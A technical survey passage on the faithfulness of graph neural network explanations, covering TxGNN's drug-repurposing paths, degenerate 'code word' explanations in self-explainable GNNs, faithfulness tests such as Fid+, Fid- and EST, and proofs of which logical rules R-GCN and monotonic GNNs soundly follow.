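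Albumin is the most common protein in blood plasma, and it carries many drugs around the body. Tretinoin is one of them, but that doesn't distinguish it from the others. Suppose the graph links 400 drugs to albumin. The path then fits all 400 equally well, while a path through a protein with three known drugs would narrow the choice to three. Because link scores don't depend on the query, the links from the syndrome to albumin have the same importance for each of the 400 drugs, and only the last link differs.

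The albumin path may still be faithful, meaning that TxGNN did use the link. The prediction would then rest partly on a property that tretinoin shares with hundreds of unsuitable drugs, and a clinician should trust it less. A reader who takes every displayed path as support for the treatment would instead trust it more. Showing how many drugs are connected to each protein on a path would help. Clinicians can also check for themselves by asking for the paths to a drug that TxGNN ranks near the bottom for the same disease. If albumin appears there too, it doesn't explain why tretinoin ranked first.

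Huang and colleagues consider these paths consistent with medical evidence. They mention that tretinoin stimulates collagen production in the skin, which could improve scars, but the paths contain blood vessels and a carrier protein, not skin. They also cite a database entry that associates some subtypes of the syndrome with a mutation in the albumin gene, and a weak link to a gene they write as "ALDH1AI". The path contains ALDH1A2, a different gene, and the study they cite for the link is about cervical cancer, judging by its title. With a graph this large and a literature this broad, one can find some support for almost any path, so agreement found after the fact is weak evidence. The agreement would be more convincing if reviewers had judged the paths without knowing which ones the mask had selected.

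### Checks in later work

The TxGNN preprint first appeared in 2023, and the journal paper followed in September 2024. Harvard Medical School's *New AI model identifies drug candidates for thousands of rare diseases* announced that the tool was free and encouraged clinician-scientists to use it, so questions about its paths matter in practice.

Some later systems test individual paths more directly. DBR-X, the model in *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*, has a separate module for finding paths. Its evaluation includes insertion, deletion and stability tests, as well as a comparison of the paths with hand-compiled drug mechanisms. A path through albumin should do badly in this comparison unless the curators considered transport part of how the drug works. The comparison measures plausibility, though, and is only possible for drugs whose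 mechanism is already known.

That is a serious restriction for new uses. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* presents XAIPath, which focuses on simple paths. In a manual check of its top ten predictions for 15 diseases, 31.3% had an association already described in the literature and 51.3% had none, so about half of the predictions had no published association to check a path against.

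The graph also limits what any path can show. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues, who developed a similar tool for rare diseases called rd-explainer, found that the graph's structure affected how well they could explain predictions. In TxGNN's graph, carrier proteins and widely active genes connect almost any drug to any disease in a few steps. Removing or relabelling such links might improve the explanations more than a better mask would.

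Newer models may also need different masks, because GraphMask's gates work on messages between neighbours in a GNN. *Network Medicine GPT* (Baumbach, 2026) describes NetMedGPT, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of a medical graph and uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and others have built a mask like GraphMask's for transformers, which switches off parts of the input, but researchers would first have to show that it works on medical graphs.

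## When a model's own explanation is unrelated to its decision: tests of faithfulness

GraphMask explains TxGNN after training, so one can always doubt whether its mask matches what the network does. Self-explainable GNNs are an attempt to remove that doubt by making the explanation part of the prediction. Such a model has two parts. An extractor $e$ looks at the whole graph $G$ and selects a small part of it, $R$. A classifier $g$ then predicts from $R$ alone:

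$$f(G) = g(e(G)), \qquad R = e(G)$$

The extractor gives every node or link a relevance score between 0 and 1, and $R$ contains those with the highest scores. Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together, rewarding correct predictions and usually penalising large selections. Since the classifier receives only $R$ as input, it seems natural to conclude that $R$ is the reason for the prediction.

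Graph neural networks (GNNs) built to explain themselves can still give explanations unrelated to their decisions. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations both in these models and in the measures of their faithfulness. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proved that several well-known models of this kind can be perfectly accurate while giving "degenerate" explanations, which select nodes that occur in every graph and carry no information about the answer. Most experiments on this question test models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules that may or may not cause mutations, rather than models that predict missing facts.

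### A green node that means "no"

In Azzolin and colleagues' example, each graph contains one green node, one violet node, and a random number of red and blue nodes. The correct answer is "yes" if blue nodes outnumber red ones and "no" otherwise. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so they can't help determine the answer.

Now suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It passes on the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise. The classifier answers "yes" when it receives violet and "no" when it receives green. This model is always right, but its explanation for a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones is a green node. That node signals the result of the count to the classifier but doesn't show the counting that led to the decision.

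Training can favour this solution because code words are short. One of the models, SMGNN, adds a penalty of $\lambda/|V|$ for each selected node, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph. In a graph with 30 red nodes, 20 blue ones, a green one and a violet one, the penalty for showing all 30 red nodes is $30\lambda/52$, or 0.58$\lambda$. The penalty for showing only the green node is 0.02$\lambda$. Both explanations lead to the correct answer, so the green node has the lower loss.

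The theorem covers the models SMGNN, GSAT, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin. It assumes that the extractor makes clear-cut selections and that every graph contains a common node for each possible answer. Under these conditions, a model that uses the common nodes as code words reaches the lowest possible loss. Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to groups of nodes that needn't occur in every graph. A code made of uninformative groups does at least as well as the true explanation if the groups are no larger. These results show that degenerate solutions are among the best available, but they don't establish that training will find them.

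The choice of code word is also arbitrary. If the extractor and the classifier both swap green and violet, the new model makes the same predictions. A user comparing the two models would see the green node given as the reason for "no" in one and for "yes" in the other.

### Removing the explanation, or everything else

The standard tests of faithfulness for GNNs change the graph and check whether the predicted class changes. The two best-known measures are

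$$\text{Fid}^- = \mathbb{1}[\,f(R) \neq f(G)\,], \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = \mathbb{1}[\,f(G \setminus R) \neq f(G)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they don't. Fid- keeps only the explanation, and a good explanation should leave the prediction unchanged, so a low value is better. Fid+ removes the explanation and keeps the rest, so a high value is better. They are quick tests of sufficiency and necessity, without the retraining that Kelpie's tests need.

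The green node passes the tests of both sufficiency and necessity. If the model receives the green node alone, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes. A tie means "no", so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. If the green node is missing from the original graph, the extractor can't signal "no", and the classifier's output falls to 0.5, which counts as a change. Removing only links doesn't expose the problem either, because the answer depends on the number of nodes. The more general problem with necessity tests here is that the classifier needs the code word, even though it is irrelevant to the decision.

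Developers can also produce such explanations deliberately, for instance to hide that a model uses a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues used models of this kind to test the measures, since a good measure should reject explanations known to be unfaithful. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if at least one of up to 50 changes to the graph alters the prediction or makes it very uncertain, while a necessity measure rejects it if the prediction stays the same after a change. The table shows the share of explanations that each measure rejected for SMGNN. "Links" removes random links outside the explanation, "Swap" replaces everything outside it with material from another graph, and EST is the paper's own measure.

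| Data | Fid+ | Fid- | Links | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 20% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits | 58% | 88% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 5% | 59% | 72% | 99% | 96% |
| Tweets | 44% | 8% | 4% | 14% | 54% |

On MUTAG, the explanations consisted of hydrogen or carbon atoms, which are little help in predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, yet 95% of them passed the Fid+ test. On the tweets, the explanations were a comma or a full stop, and 92% passed the Fid- test.

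Comparing explanations with human expectations is also unreliable. In a further test, the models' explanations showed the handwritten digit, as most people would expect, but the images also contained two coloured patches that revealed the answer. When Azzolin and colleagues swapped the colours, SMGNN's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.1% and GSAT's from 99.9% to 3.4%. Both models depended heavily on the patches, which neither explanation included.

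### Adding the rest of the graph back in pieces

EST stands for Extension Sufficiency Test. It is based on the idea that if $R$ is enough for the prediction, then $R$ together with any other piece of the graph should be enough too. The measure is the largest change in the output over all such extensions:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. There are too many extensions to try them all, so the test samples them. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each node outside it with a probability of one half, and then does the same for the links.

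In the earlier graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, a sample that keeps both blue nodes and only one red node has a blue majority, so the answer is no longer "no". About 19% of samples contain more blue nodes than red ones, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one. But in a graph with 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, only about one sample in a million has a blue majority. This probably explains why EST rejected only about half of the explanations for the coloured graphs. With more samples, its rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other measures barely improved or levelled off at around 17%.

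A measure could also score well in the table by rejecting everything, so Azzolin and colleagues ran the tests on explanations that do contain enough information, such as all the red nodes when the answer is "no". On the coloured graphs, EST wrongly rejected about 1% of these, while the swap measure rejected 76% to 93%. The swap measure's 99% on MUTAG is therefore weak evidence that it detects unfaithful explanations.

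EST was not checked this way on MUTAG, because nobody knows exactly which parts of a molecule are sufficient for the model. Dropping half the atoms of a molecule often leaves something chemically meaningless, and a model may change its prediction for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms to miss fewer bad explanations. EST also can't detect unnecessary parts in an explanation. An explanation that contains the whole graph always passes, since there is nothing left to add.

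### The same failure in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models in the usual way, without steering them towards any particular explanation, but with settings that favour short ones. The results varied widely:

| Data and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
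| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| MUTAG, SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | single atoms |
| Tweets, DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common words |
| Tweets, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Tweets, GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole tweet |

The three models for tweets are about equally accurate, but one model's explanations consist of emotional words, another's of punctuation, and the third's of the whole tweet, so a user cannot tell from accuracy which explanation to believe. The theorem does not cover DIR, because DIR always selects a fixed share of the graph, but DIR had the same problem when that share was small. Azzolin and colleagues had reduced that share from 60% to 10% for the tweets.

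Some of these failures may therefore be due to unusually strong pressure for short explanations. But *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) found that when the penalty for length is weak, explanations include many unnecessary links, and models trained with different random seeds then produce different explanations. Developers have to choose a penalty between these two extremes, and can't rely on accuracy to choose it.

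### Running the model on its own explanation

One response is to train for faithfulness directly. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, start from a simple check. If a model receives its own explanation as input, it should select the same explanation again:

$$e(G) = e(e(G))$$

Existing models often fail this check because some links drop out on the second pass and others gain importance. Tai and colleagues therefore train the model normally, freeze the part that computes the vectors, and then fine-tune the rest with an extra penalty for the difference between the two explanations. They report better explanations on several benchmarks.

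In a follow-up, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause. The extractor scores a link using the vectors of the two nodes it connects, and those vectors depend on messages from neighbouring nodes. Many of these messages are weaker on the second pass, so the scores change. The paper's hypothesis is that the model has learned a stable signal that some links are important or unimportant, while the other links' scores depend mostly on their surroundings. Consistent with this, the links that human annotators had marked as important usually kept their scores, and mainly the unimportant ones changed. When the penalty for length was very strong, the important links became unstable too, and SMGNN's accuracy on one dataset dropped from at least 95% to 81%.

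This suggests a correction that requires no training. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are a link's scores on the two passes, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an important link scores 0.7 both times, and an unimportant one scores 0.8 and then 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the first keeps its 0.7 and the second falls to 0.4, which puts them in the right order. Across four models and four datasets, the correction improved the agreement with human annotations in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It takes only 4% to 6% more computing time, whereas combining the explanations of five separately trained models takes about 400% more.

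The results for Fid- were mixed, and Tai and colleagues argue that this measure favours long explanations. One model, GAT, had an almost perfect Fid- on a dataset of molecules, with only 0.37% of predictions changing, but its link scores averaged 0.89 out of 1, so its explanations left out very little. The correction shortens explanations, which can worsen Fid- even when only irrelevant links disappear. Tai and colleagues therefore rely mainly on agreement with human annotations. This agreement measures plausibility, and the test with the coloured patches shows how misleading that can be.

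Self-consistency also doesn't solve the problem of code words. Tai and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should be self-consistent, but a self-consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. Given only the green node, the extractor in the example selects it again, so the explanation is perfectly self-consistent. Training for self-consistency may well remove noise from explanations that are roughly right, but it doesn't penalize a code that works.

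### Two ways to remove a link

Even a simple removal test is ambiguous, because removing a link can mean deleting it from the graph or silencing the message that passes along it, as *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) points out. The difference matters when a network averages messages. Suppose drug X resembles three other drugs, and R-GCN gives each of their messages a weight of one third. If we delete two of these links, X has only one similar drug left, so the weight of its message rises to 1. If we silence the two messages instead, X still has three similar drugs, and the weight stays at one third. If the remaining message is −3, the result is −3 after deletion and −1 after silencing.

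Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting links and silencing them agree when a network adds up messages with fixed weights, but can disagree when the weights depend on the number of neighbours or on attention. They ranked links by importance using each method, then tested both rankings with both methods. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking looked better under the method used to build it. An evaluator can therefore unintentionally favour one explanation method over another. Even a fixed ranking from GNNExplainer received different scores under the two tests in seven of the 11 combinations.

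All these experiments classified whole graphs, but the argument concerns the network's layers, so it also applies to link prediction with R-GCN whenever the weights depend on the number of neighbours. The size of the effect there has not been tested. GraphMask replaces messages and leaves the graph intact, so its scores are closer to silencing, and checking them by deleting links tests something different from what they measure. Deletion is better for finding out what the model would predict if a fact were missing from the graph, while silencing is better for finding out whether the model used the message.

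### Links without arrows

Some networks can only process links that run in both directions, so developers often remove the links' directions before training. Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured how this affects explanations. They trained networks with and without directions on test graphs they built, in which the direction of certain links matters. The table shows how well the explanations from GNNExplainer and a similar method, PGExplainer, matched the known correct ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

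| Test graphs | Method | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction matters (DiLink-Motif) | GNNExplainer | 0.793 | 0.914 |
| Direction matters (DiLink-Motif) | PGExplainer | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| Direction irrelevant (BA-Shapes) | GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.926 |

Keeping the arrows clearly helped where direction mattered and did no harm where it didn't. But the experiment changed the network along with the explanation. A network trained without arrows can't use them, so an explanation that ignores direction may describe it quite accurately. The lower scores may then be the fault of the network rather than of GNNExplainer. (Readers who compare papers should also check the definitions, since Sun, Li and Dong use "Fid+" for a measure that keeps the explanation and "Fid-" for one that removes it, the opposite of the usual convention.)

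A knowledge graph model can also lose the direction of a relation at the last step. R-GCN's messages preserve direction, but the final score often comes from DistMult, which gives the same score when head and tail are reversed. An explanation of such a model might show a path whose arrows all make biological sense, even though the last step does not depend on the direction of the predicted link.

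### Explanations that help a new model

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test that doesn't depend on removing anything. They train a new network and penalise it for responding to nodes that the explanations left out. They then test it on data that differ from the training data, for example on heavier molecules. The explanation method's score is the percentage by which the new network outperforms an ordinary one:

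$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

If the ordinary network gets 70% right on the heavier molecules and the guided one gets 77%, the score is 10%. The reasoning is that real causes keep working when circumstances change, while accidental correlations often don't. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models to study the score, using eight explanation methods, four types of network and four datasets, two of which contain real molecules.

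The green and violet nodes would probably fail this test, because a network that has to ignore the red and blue nodes can't learn to compare how many there are of each. But the test doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a model recognises toxic molecules by a feature that only happened to be common in the training data. A faithful explanation would identify that feature, but it would get a low score because a new network that relied on the feature would do badly on other molecules. The test is more useful to a chemist looking for the cause of toxicity than to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

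### From whole graphs to missing facts

Azzolin and colleagues point out that code words can also occur when a model classifies single nodes, such as by whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. Their experiments don't cover link prediction, but much of the argument seems to apply. Suppose a model selects a few facts about drug X and disease Y, then scores "X treats Y" from those facts alone. The graph contains many potential code words, since proteins such as albumin are connected to hundreds of drugs. The extractor could select the link to albumin when it predicts "yes" for other reasons, and a link to some common enzyme when it predicts "no". A clinician would see a weak biological argument and could not tell that the prediction had a different basis.

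Such a code is harder to use for ranking. A link predictor has to rank thousands of candidates, but with only two code words, every drug that gets a "yes" has the same score. The code would need many different code words or finely graded relevance scores. The theorem assumes clear-cut selections and one code word per answer, so it doesn't show whether training would find this more complex code.

Post-hoc methods are less prone to this failure because a code works only if the selecting and predicting parts learn it together. GraphMask learns its gates after training, when the network's weights are fixed and cannot adapt to a code. Its masks can still mislead for the reasons given for TxGNN.

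EST would need some changes before it could test explanations of missing facts. Embedding models would need retraining for each sampled graph. A GNN would not, but the rank of disease Y also depends on the scores of all the other diseases. Dropping half the facts would change many of those scores, so another disease might overtake Y even if the explanation fully supports the link between X and Y. Nearly every short explanation would then fail. A more sensible test would measure the change in the pair's own score, such as TxGNN's likelihood, and sample only from the facts near the drug and the disease.

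## Rules a graph neural network can be proved to follow: the R-GCN experiments

EST, the test from the previous section, samples only a few dozen extensions of an explanation, so it can miss one that would change the prediction. For some graph neural networks, one can prove that no extension would, which means the network follows the explanation as a rule. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) developed such proofs for R-GCN, the network that TxGNN closely resembles. They also found a way to prove that some extension would change the prediction. After ordinary training, R-GCN followed no rules at all, even on data they had built from simple rules.

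### Rules that hold on every graph

The rules come from Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. A Datalog rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, for example

$$\text{inhibits}(x, y) \rightarrow \text{binds}(x, y)$$

Each letter can stand for any entity. To apply the rule, a program finds every way to replace the letters with entities so that the condition matches a stored fact, and adds the corresponding conclusion each time. If the graph contains (drug X, inhibits, protein P), the program adds (drug X, binds, protein P).

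A rule $r$ is sound for a network $N$ if the network predicts everything the rule concludes, on every possible graph $D$:

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad \text{for every } D$$

Here $T_r(D)$ is the set of the rule's conclusions and $T_N(D)$ is the set of the network's predictions. Soundness is a property of the model, so a sound rule may be false of real drugs, but the model always predicts the rule's conclusions. An embedding model may fail to do so even for a high-confidence rule from AnyBURL. An expert who knows that the rule above is sound and finds "X inhibits P" in the graph can be certain that the model predicts that X binds P, whatever else the graph contains.

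### How a negative weight breaks a rule

Datalog rules of this kind are monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Once the graph contains "X inhibits P", no further fact about X or P can stop the rule from applying. A neural network need not be monotonic, so adding a fact to the graph may remove one of its predictions.

Suppose a network predicts "X binds P" when the score is at least 1. The fact that X inhibits P adds 2 to the score, and a negative weight subtracts 0.5 for each extra neighbour. With one extra neighbour, the score is 1.5 and the network predicts binding. With three, the score is 0.5 and the network no longer predicts it, although X still inhibits P. This single counterexample proves that the rule "if X inhibits P, then X binds P" is unsound for this network, even if the graph doesn't resemble real data.

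Without negative weights, the problem doesn't arise for networks that add up the messages from a node's neighbours or take the largest. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that each monotonic network of this type is equivalent to a set of Datalog rules, which makes the same predictions as the network on every graph. Some of these rules may require two variables to stand for different entities. Standard R-GCN has negative weights, so this result doesn't apply to it, but some of its outputs might still be monotonic.

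### Sorting the outputs

Morris and colleagues looked for such outputs one relation at a time. A node in their network's input graph can stand for a pair of entities, such as drug X and protein P. The last layer computes a vector for this node, with one number per relation, and the network predicts "X binds P" if the number for "binds" reaches the threshold. Each position in a layer's vector is called a channel, so every relation has its own output channel.

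The sorting uses only the network's weights. At the start, adding facts to the graph can only raise a channel's value, because a property changes from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The method then tracks the direction in which values can change from layer to layer. A positive weight keeps that direction and a negative weight reverses it, so a value that can only fall makes a contribution that can only rise if its weight is negative. The condition for neighbours' messages is stricter, because a new neighbour adds a new term to the sum.

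An output channel is increasing if all its contributions can only rise as facts are added to the graph. The paper defines a channel as stable if it receives nothing that depends on the graph. New facts therefore can't affect a stable channel. It has the same value everywhere, so the network predicts the channel's relation either for every pair it considers or for none.

A channel is unbounded if adding enough facts can always push it below the threshold. For a two-layer network, the proof attaches a new middle node to the node being scored, then attaches more and more new nodes to the middle node. Suppose each of these raises the middle node's value by 0.4, and that value enters the final score with a weight of −0.5. Each then lowers the score by 0.2, so six of them reduce a score of 2 to 0.8, below a threshold of 1. Because the score keeps falling as nodes are added, the same construction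 gives a counterexample to any rule for that relation, however many conditions the rule has.

Increasing and stable channels allow a simple check of whether a rule is sound. To test whether "inhibits" implies "binds", one runs the network on a graph whose only fact is (a, inhibits, b), where a and b are placeholders for two different entities. A second graph, with only the fact (a, inhibits, a), covers the case where the two entities are the same. Any graph that meets the rule's condition contains a copy of one of these graphs, and its other facts can't lower the score. If the network predicts the matching "binds" fact on both test graphs, it will therefore do so on every graph that meets the condition. If it fails on either, that graph is a counterexample and the rule is unsound.

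### No sound rule at 99.66% accuracy

A fair test needs data that contains rules to learn, so Morris and colleagues used LogInfer, which applies chosen rules to an existing graph and adds their conclusions. They applied it to WN18RR, the graph of word meanings, and to FB15k-237. Some rules were of the form "inhibits implies binds", which they call a hierarchy. Others were symmetric, as in "if X resembles Z, then Z resembles X". In the WN-superhier data, they included far more conclusions of hierarchy rules than usual, to make the rules as easy to learn as possible. They also tested on three ordinary benchmarks, and in each case trained ten networks with different random seeds.

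Standard R-GCN had no sound rule on any of the 11 datasets. Every output channel of every network was unbounded, and 1,000 random trials per network were enough to show this. On WN-superhier, the networks nevertheless classified 99.66% of the test facts correctly.

Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is no evidence that a model has learned the rules behind its data, and they question how well such models generalise. The accuracy does show that the networks imitate the rules closely on graphs like those they were trained on. It is harder to say how badly they fail on other graphs, because a rule is unsound if it fails on even one possible graph. If each extra neighbour in the earlier example subtracted 0.001 points instead of 0.5, the rule would fail only with more than 1,000 extra neighbours. It would still be unsound, but a pharmacologist could rely on it for most proteins.

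The reported results don't distinguish these cases because they don't include how large the counterexamples have to be. Publishing each rule with the number of added nodes at which it first fails would be useful, since a rule that fails after three new facts is useless as an explanation, while one that fails only after 50,000 is nearly as good as a sound one. Morris and colleagues list weaker definitions of soundness as future work.

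The proof is also for a slightly different network from the one in the opening section. R-GCN often divides the sum of messages by the number of neighbours, whereas Morris and colleagues assume a fixed divisor and set it to 1. This matters for the counterexamples because averaging a thousand identical messages gives the same result as a single message.

### The price of removing negative weights

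A simple remedy is to set every negative weight to zero after each training step. All channels are then increasing or stable, and any rule can be checked. The table compares this version with standard R-GCN. Half of the test facts in these data are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last column shows how many of the monotonic rules used to build the data were sound for the restricted network. For standard R-GCN, this figure is always zero.

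| Data | Standard accuracy | Accuracy without negative weights | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-superhier | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| WN-sym | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| FB-hier | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| FB-sym | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 83.32% | 62.74% | 50% |

In the first four rows, the restriction does no harm and even helps, presumably because those datasets contain only monotonic rules to learn. The last two datasets also contain rules with exceptions, of the form "if R(x, y) holds and y has no link of type S, then T(x, y)". A medical example is that a drug that relieves a patient's symptoms is suitable for that patient unless the patient has a recorded allergy. A monotonic network can't learn such a rule, because if it predicts "suitable" for a patient with no recorded allergy, it must still predict "suitable" after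 an allergy is added to the graph.

The false test facts for WN-hier_nmhier included cases where the exception applies, so a network that ignored exceptions would score lower. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 66.87%. On WN-cup_nmhier, the restricted network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of the facts it predicted were true, which suggests that it had learned the rules without their exceptions. Medical rules have many exceptions, and a model that must ignore every contraindication would be a poor source of advice even if its predictions were easy to explain.

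Morris and colleagues also tried a compromise. After each round of training, they set the smallest weights to zero, whether positive or negative, until more than a chosen share of the output channels was increasing or stable. On WN-hier_nmhier the results were:

| Share of channels required | Unbounded channels | Accuracy | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 100% | 89.0% | 0% |
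| More than 0% | 91% | 79.48% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 73% | 71.13% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 45% | 69.59% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 0% | 66.87% | 52% |

WN18RR has 11 relations, so the second row describes networks in which a single relation behaves monotonically. Making that one relation monotonic reduced performance by almost ten percentage points. The method deletes small weights throughout the network, not only those that affect that relation. A method that made only the relations without exceptions monotonic might reduce performance much less, but the network was not given any information about which relations those were.

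On the ordinary benchmarks, networks without negative weights were more accurate than standard ones, with the largest gap on NELLv1 (91.94% compared with 60.4%). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network can only predict a relation for two entities that already share a stored fact. Most pairs in the data used to set the threshold did not, so there was little to base the threshold on. The same limitation would make this version of R-GCN almost useless for drug repurposing, since a new use typically concerns a drug and a disease with no direct link.

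### With DistMult at the end

R-GCN usually avoids this limitation by passing its final vectors to a scoring formula such as DistMult, as TxGNN does, but the 2024 experiments did not include one. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) partly addresses this omission by studying monotonic GNNs that use scoring formulas. DistMult adds up products of three numbers, so if none of them is negative, raising any of them can't lower the score, which makes the formula monotonic. TransE can't be made monotonic in this way because it subtracts the tail's vector from the head's.

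The experiments used networks with DistMult and three other scoring formulas, trained with and without negative weights. With DistMult and maximum aggregation, where each entity takes the largest value among its neighbours' messages, accuracy on WN-hier was 89.87% with negative weights and 85.05% without them. Of the rules used to build the data, 52% were sound for the network without negative weights. On WN-sym, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 92.34%, and 88% of the rules were sound. The networks with negative weights served only for comparison and were not checked for rules, so it remains open whether the usual combination of R-GCN and DistMult has any sound rules.

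On a benchmark from Freebase, accuracy rose from 55.55% to 81.85% when the negative weights were removed. Morris and colleagues suspect that the standard networks had overfitted, but the threshold for accepting a fact may also be to blame. On the validation data, the standard networks separated true from false facts much better than the networks without negative weights, as measured by AUPRC (0.96 compared with 0.69), which doesn't depend on a threshold. But on the test data the standard networks accepted nearly everything, including most of the false facts.

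The number of sound rules is a poor measure of quality. With a formula called NAM, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound on NELLv1. This network found every true fact, but only 52% of the facts it predicted were true. If a network predicts a relation for every pair, every rule that concludes that relation is sound, and none of them explains anything. DistMult also produces unwanted rules because it gives the same score in both directions, so any sound rule that concludes "gene A regulates gene B" comes with another that concludes "gene B regulates gene A".

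A further result bears on explanations in the form of paths. Consider the rule

$$\text{binds}(x, z) \wedge \text{associated}(z, y) \rightarrow \text{treats}(x, y)$$

in which the drug binds the same protein $z$ that is associated with the disease. For monotonic networks with maximum aggregation, Morris and colleagues prove that such a rule can be sound only if a cruder one is sound too:

$$\text{binds}(x, z_1) \wedge \text{associated}(z_2, y) \rightarrow \text{treats}(x, y)$$

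Here the drug binds some protein and the disease is associated with some protein, possibly a different one. The network computes the drug's vector and the disease's vector separately, and neither vector records which protein was involved. A pharmacologist might see a path through a shared protein as a mechanism, but the network would have made the same prediction from two unconnected proteins. All entities start with the same vector in these experiments. A network that gives each protein its own starting vector could tell proteins apart, so the result doesn't carry over directly to every model with a DistMult decoder. It is still a good reason to test whether a prediction depends on the displayed path being connected.

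### When the network averages

R-GCN usually averages the values of an entity's neighbours, which breaks monotonicity even without negative weights, as *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) also proves. If an entity has one neighbour with the value 1, the average is 1. Adding a second neighbour with the value 0 lowers the average to 0.5, so the model no longer makes any prediction that needed a higher average.

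Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which monotonic rules can still be sound for such networks. They studied a broad class of rules, including those that require a certain number of neighbours of a certain kind. Any sound rule in this class reduces to simpler sound rules with only two types of condition: an entity has certain properties itself, or it has at least one neighbour, of any kind, under a certain relation.

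To see why, suppose the rule "if a person advises a graduate student, that person is a professor" is sound. It must then also hold for someone who advises one graduate student and a million people about whom the graph records nothing. The graduate student barely affects the average. As the number of unknown people grows, the score approaches that of a person who advises only unknown people. It never drops below the threshold, so that person's score can't be below it either. The rule "if a person advises anyone, that person is a professor" must therefore also be sound.

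This makes the rules easy to check with a single test graph, in which one entity has all the required properties and one neighbour is connected to it by all the required relations. But the rules can express very little. When link prediction uses nodes for pairs of entities, the conditions of a sound rule can only concern the same two entities as its conclusion, in the same order, as in "if X inhibits P, then X binds P". Such rules can't even express symmetry, because its condition has the entities in the reverse order. On WN-sym, which consists largely of symmetric relations, the averaging networks without negative weights reached 100% accuracy but had only 0.4 sound rules on average. The networks that add up messages recovered all the rules in the same data.

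Some averaging networks can't be fully described by any of these kinds of rules. Morris and Horrocks construct one that predicts a property exactly when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it, and prove that no formula of first-order logic expresses this condition. They therefore also provide a sound rule for each individual prediction. It describes everything within reach of the network's layers, including the exact number of neighbours under each relation. One such rule classifies someone as a graduate student if that person is a research assistant with exactly five publications, at least four of which the graph labels as publications. Nobody would consider five publications essential, but the rule includes the exact number because a sixth publication with a low value might reduce the average.

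On LUBM, a benchmark about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Morris and Horrocks shortened them by first looking for a sound rule of the simple type and using the long description only when there was none. Averaged over five networks, only 22 of 1,990 correct predictions had no such simple rule, but the explanations still had 11 conditions on average. A few very long rules probably account for most of that, such as the 1,914-condition rule explaining the prediction that one entity is a department.

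### Everything is a publication

The short rules are easy to read, and some of them are absurd. Among those that Morris and Horrocks found on LUBM are:

- Everything is a publication.
- Anyone who advises someone is a full professor.
- Every graduate student is a research assistant.

The first rule arises because no links in LUBM point to publications, so the network receives no messages about them. To recognise a publication, it has to give a high score to an entity without any messages. Without negative weights, adding messages can't lower that score, so the network also labels people and departments as publications. Across the five networks, accuracy on LUBM was still 91.5%, compared with 97.1% for networks with negative weights. On the Freebase benchmark, an average of 29 rules per network had no conditions. One of them predicts that any two entities the network processes are siblings.

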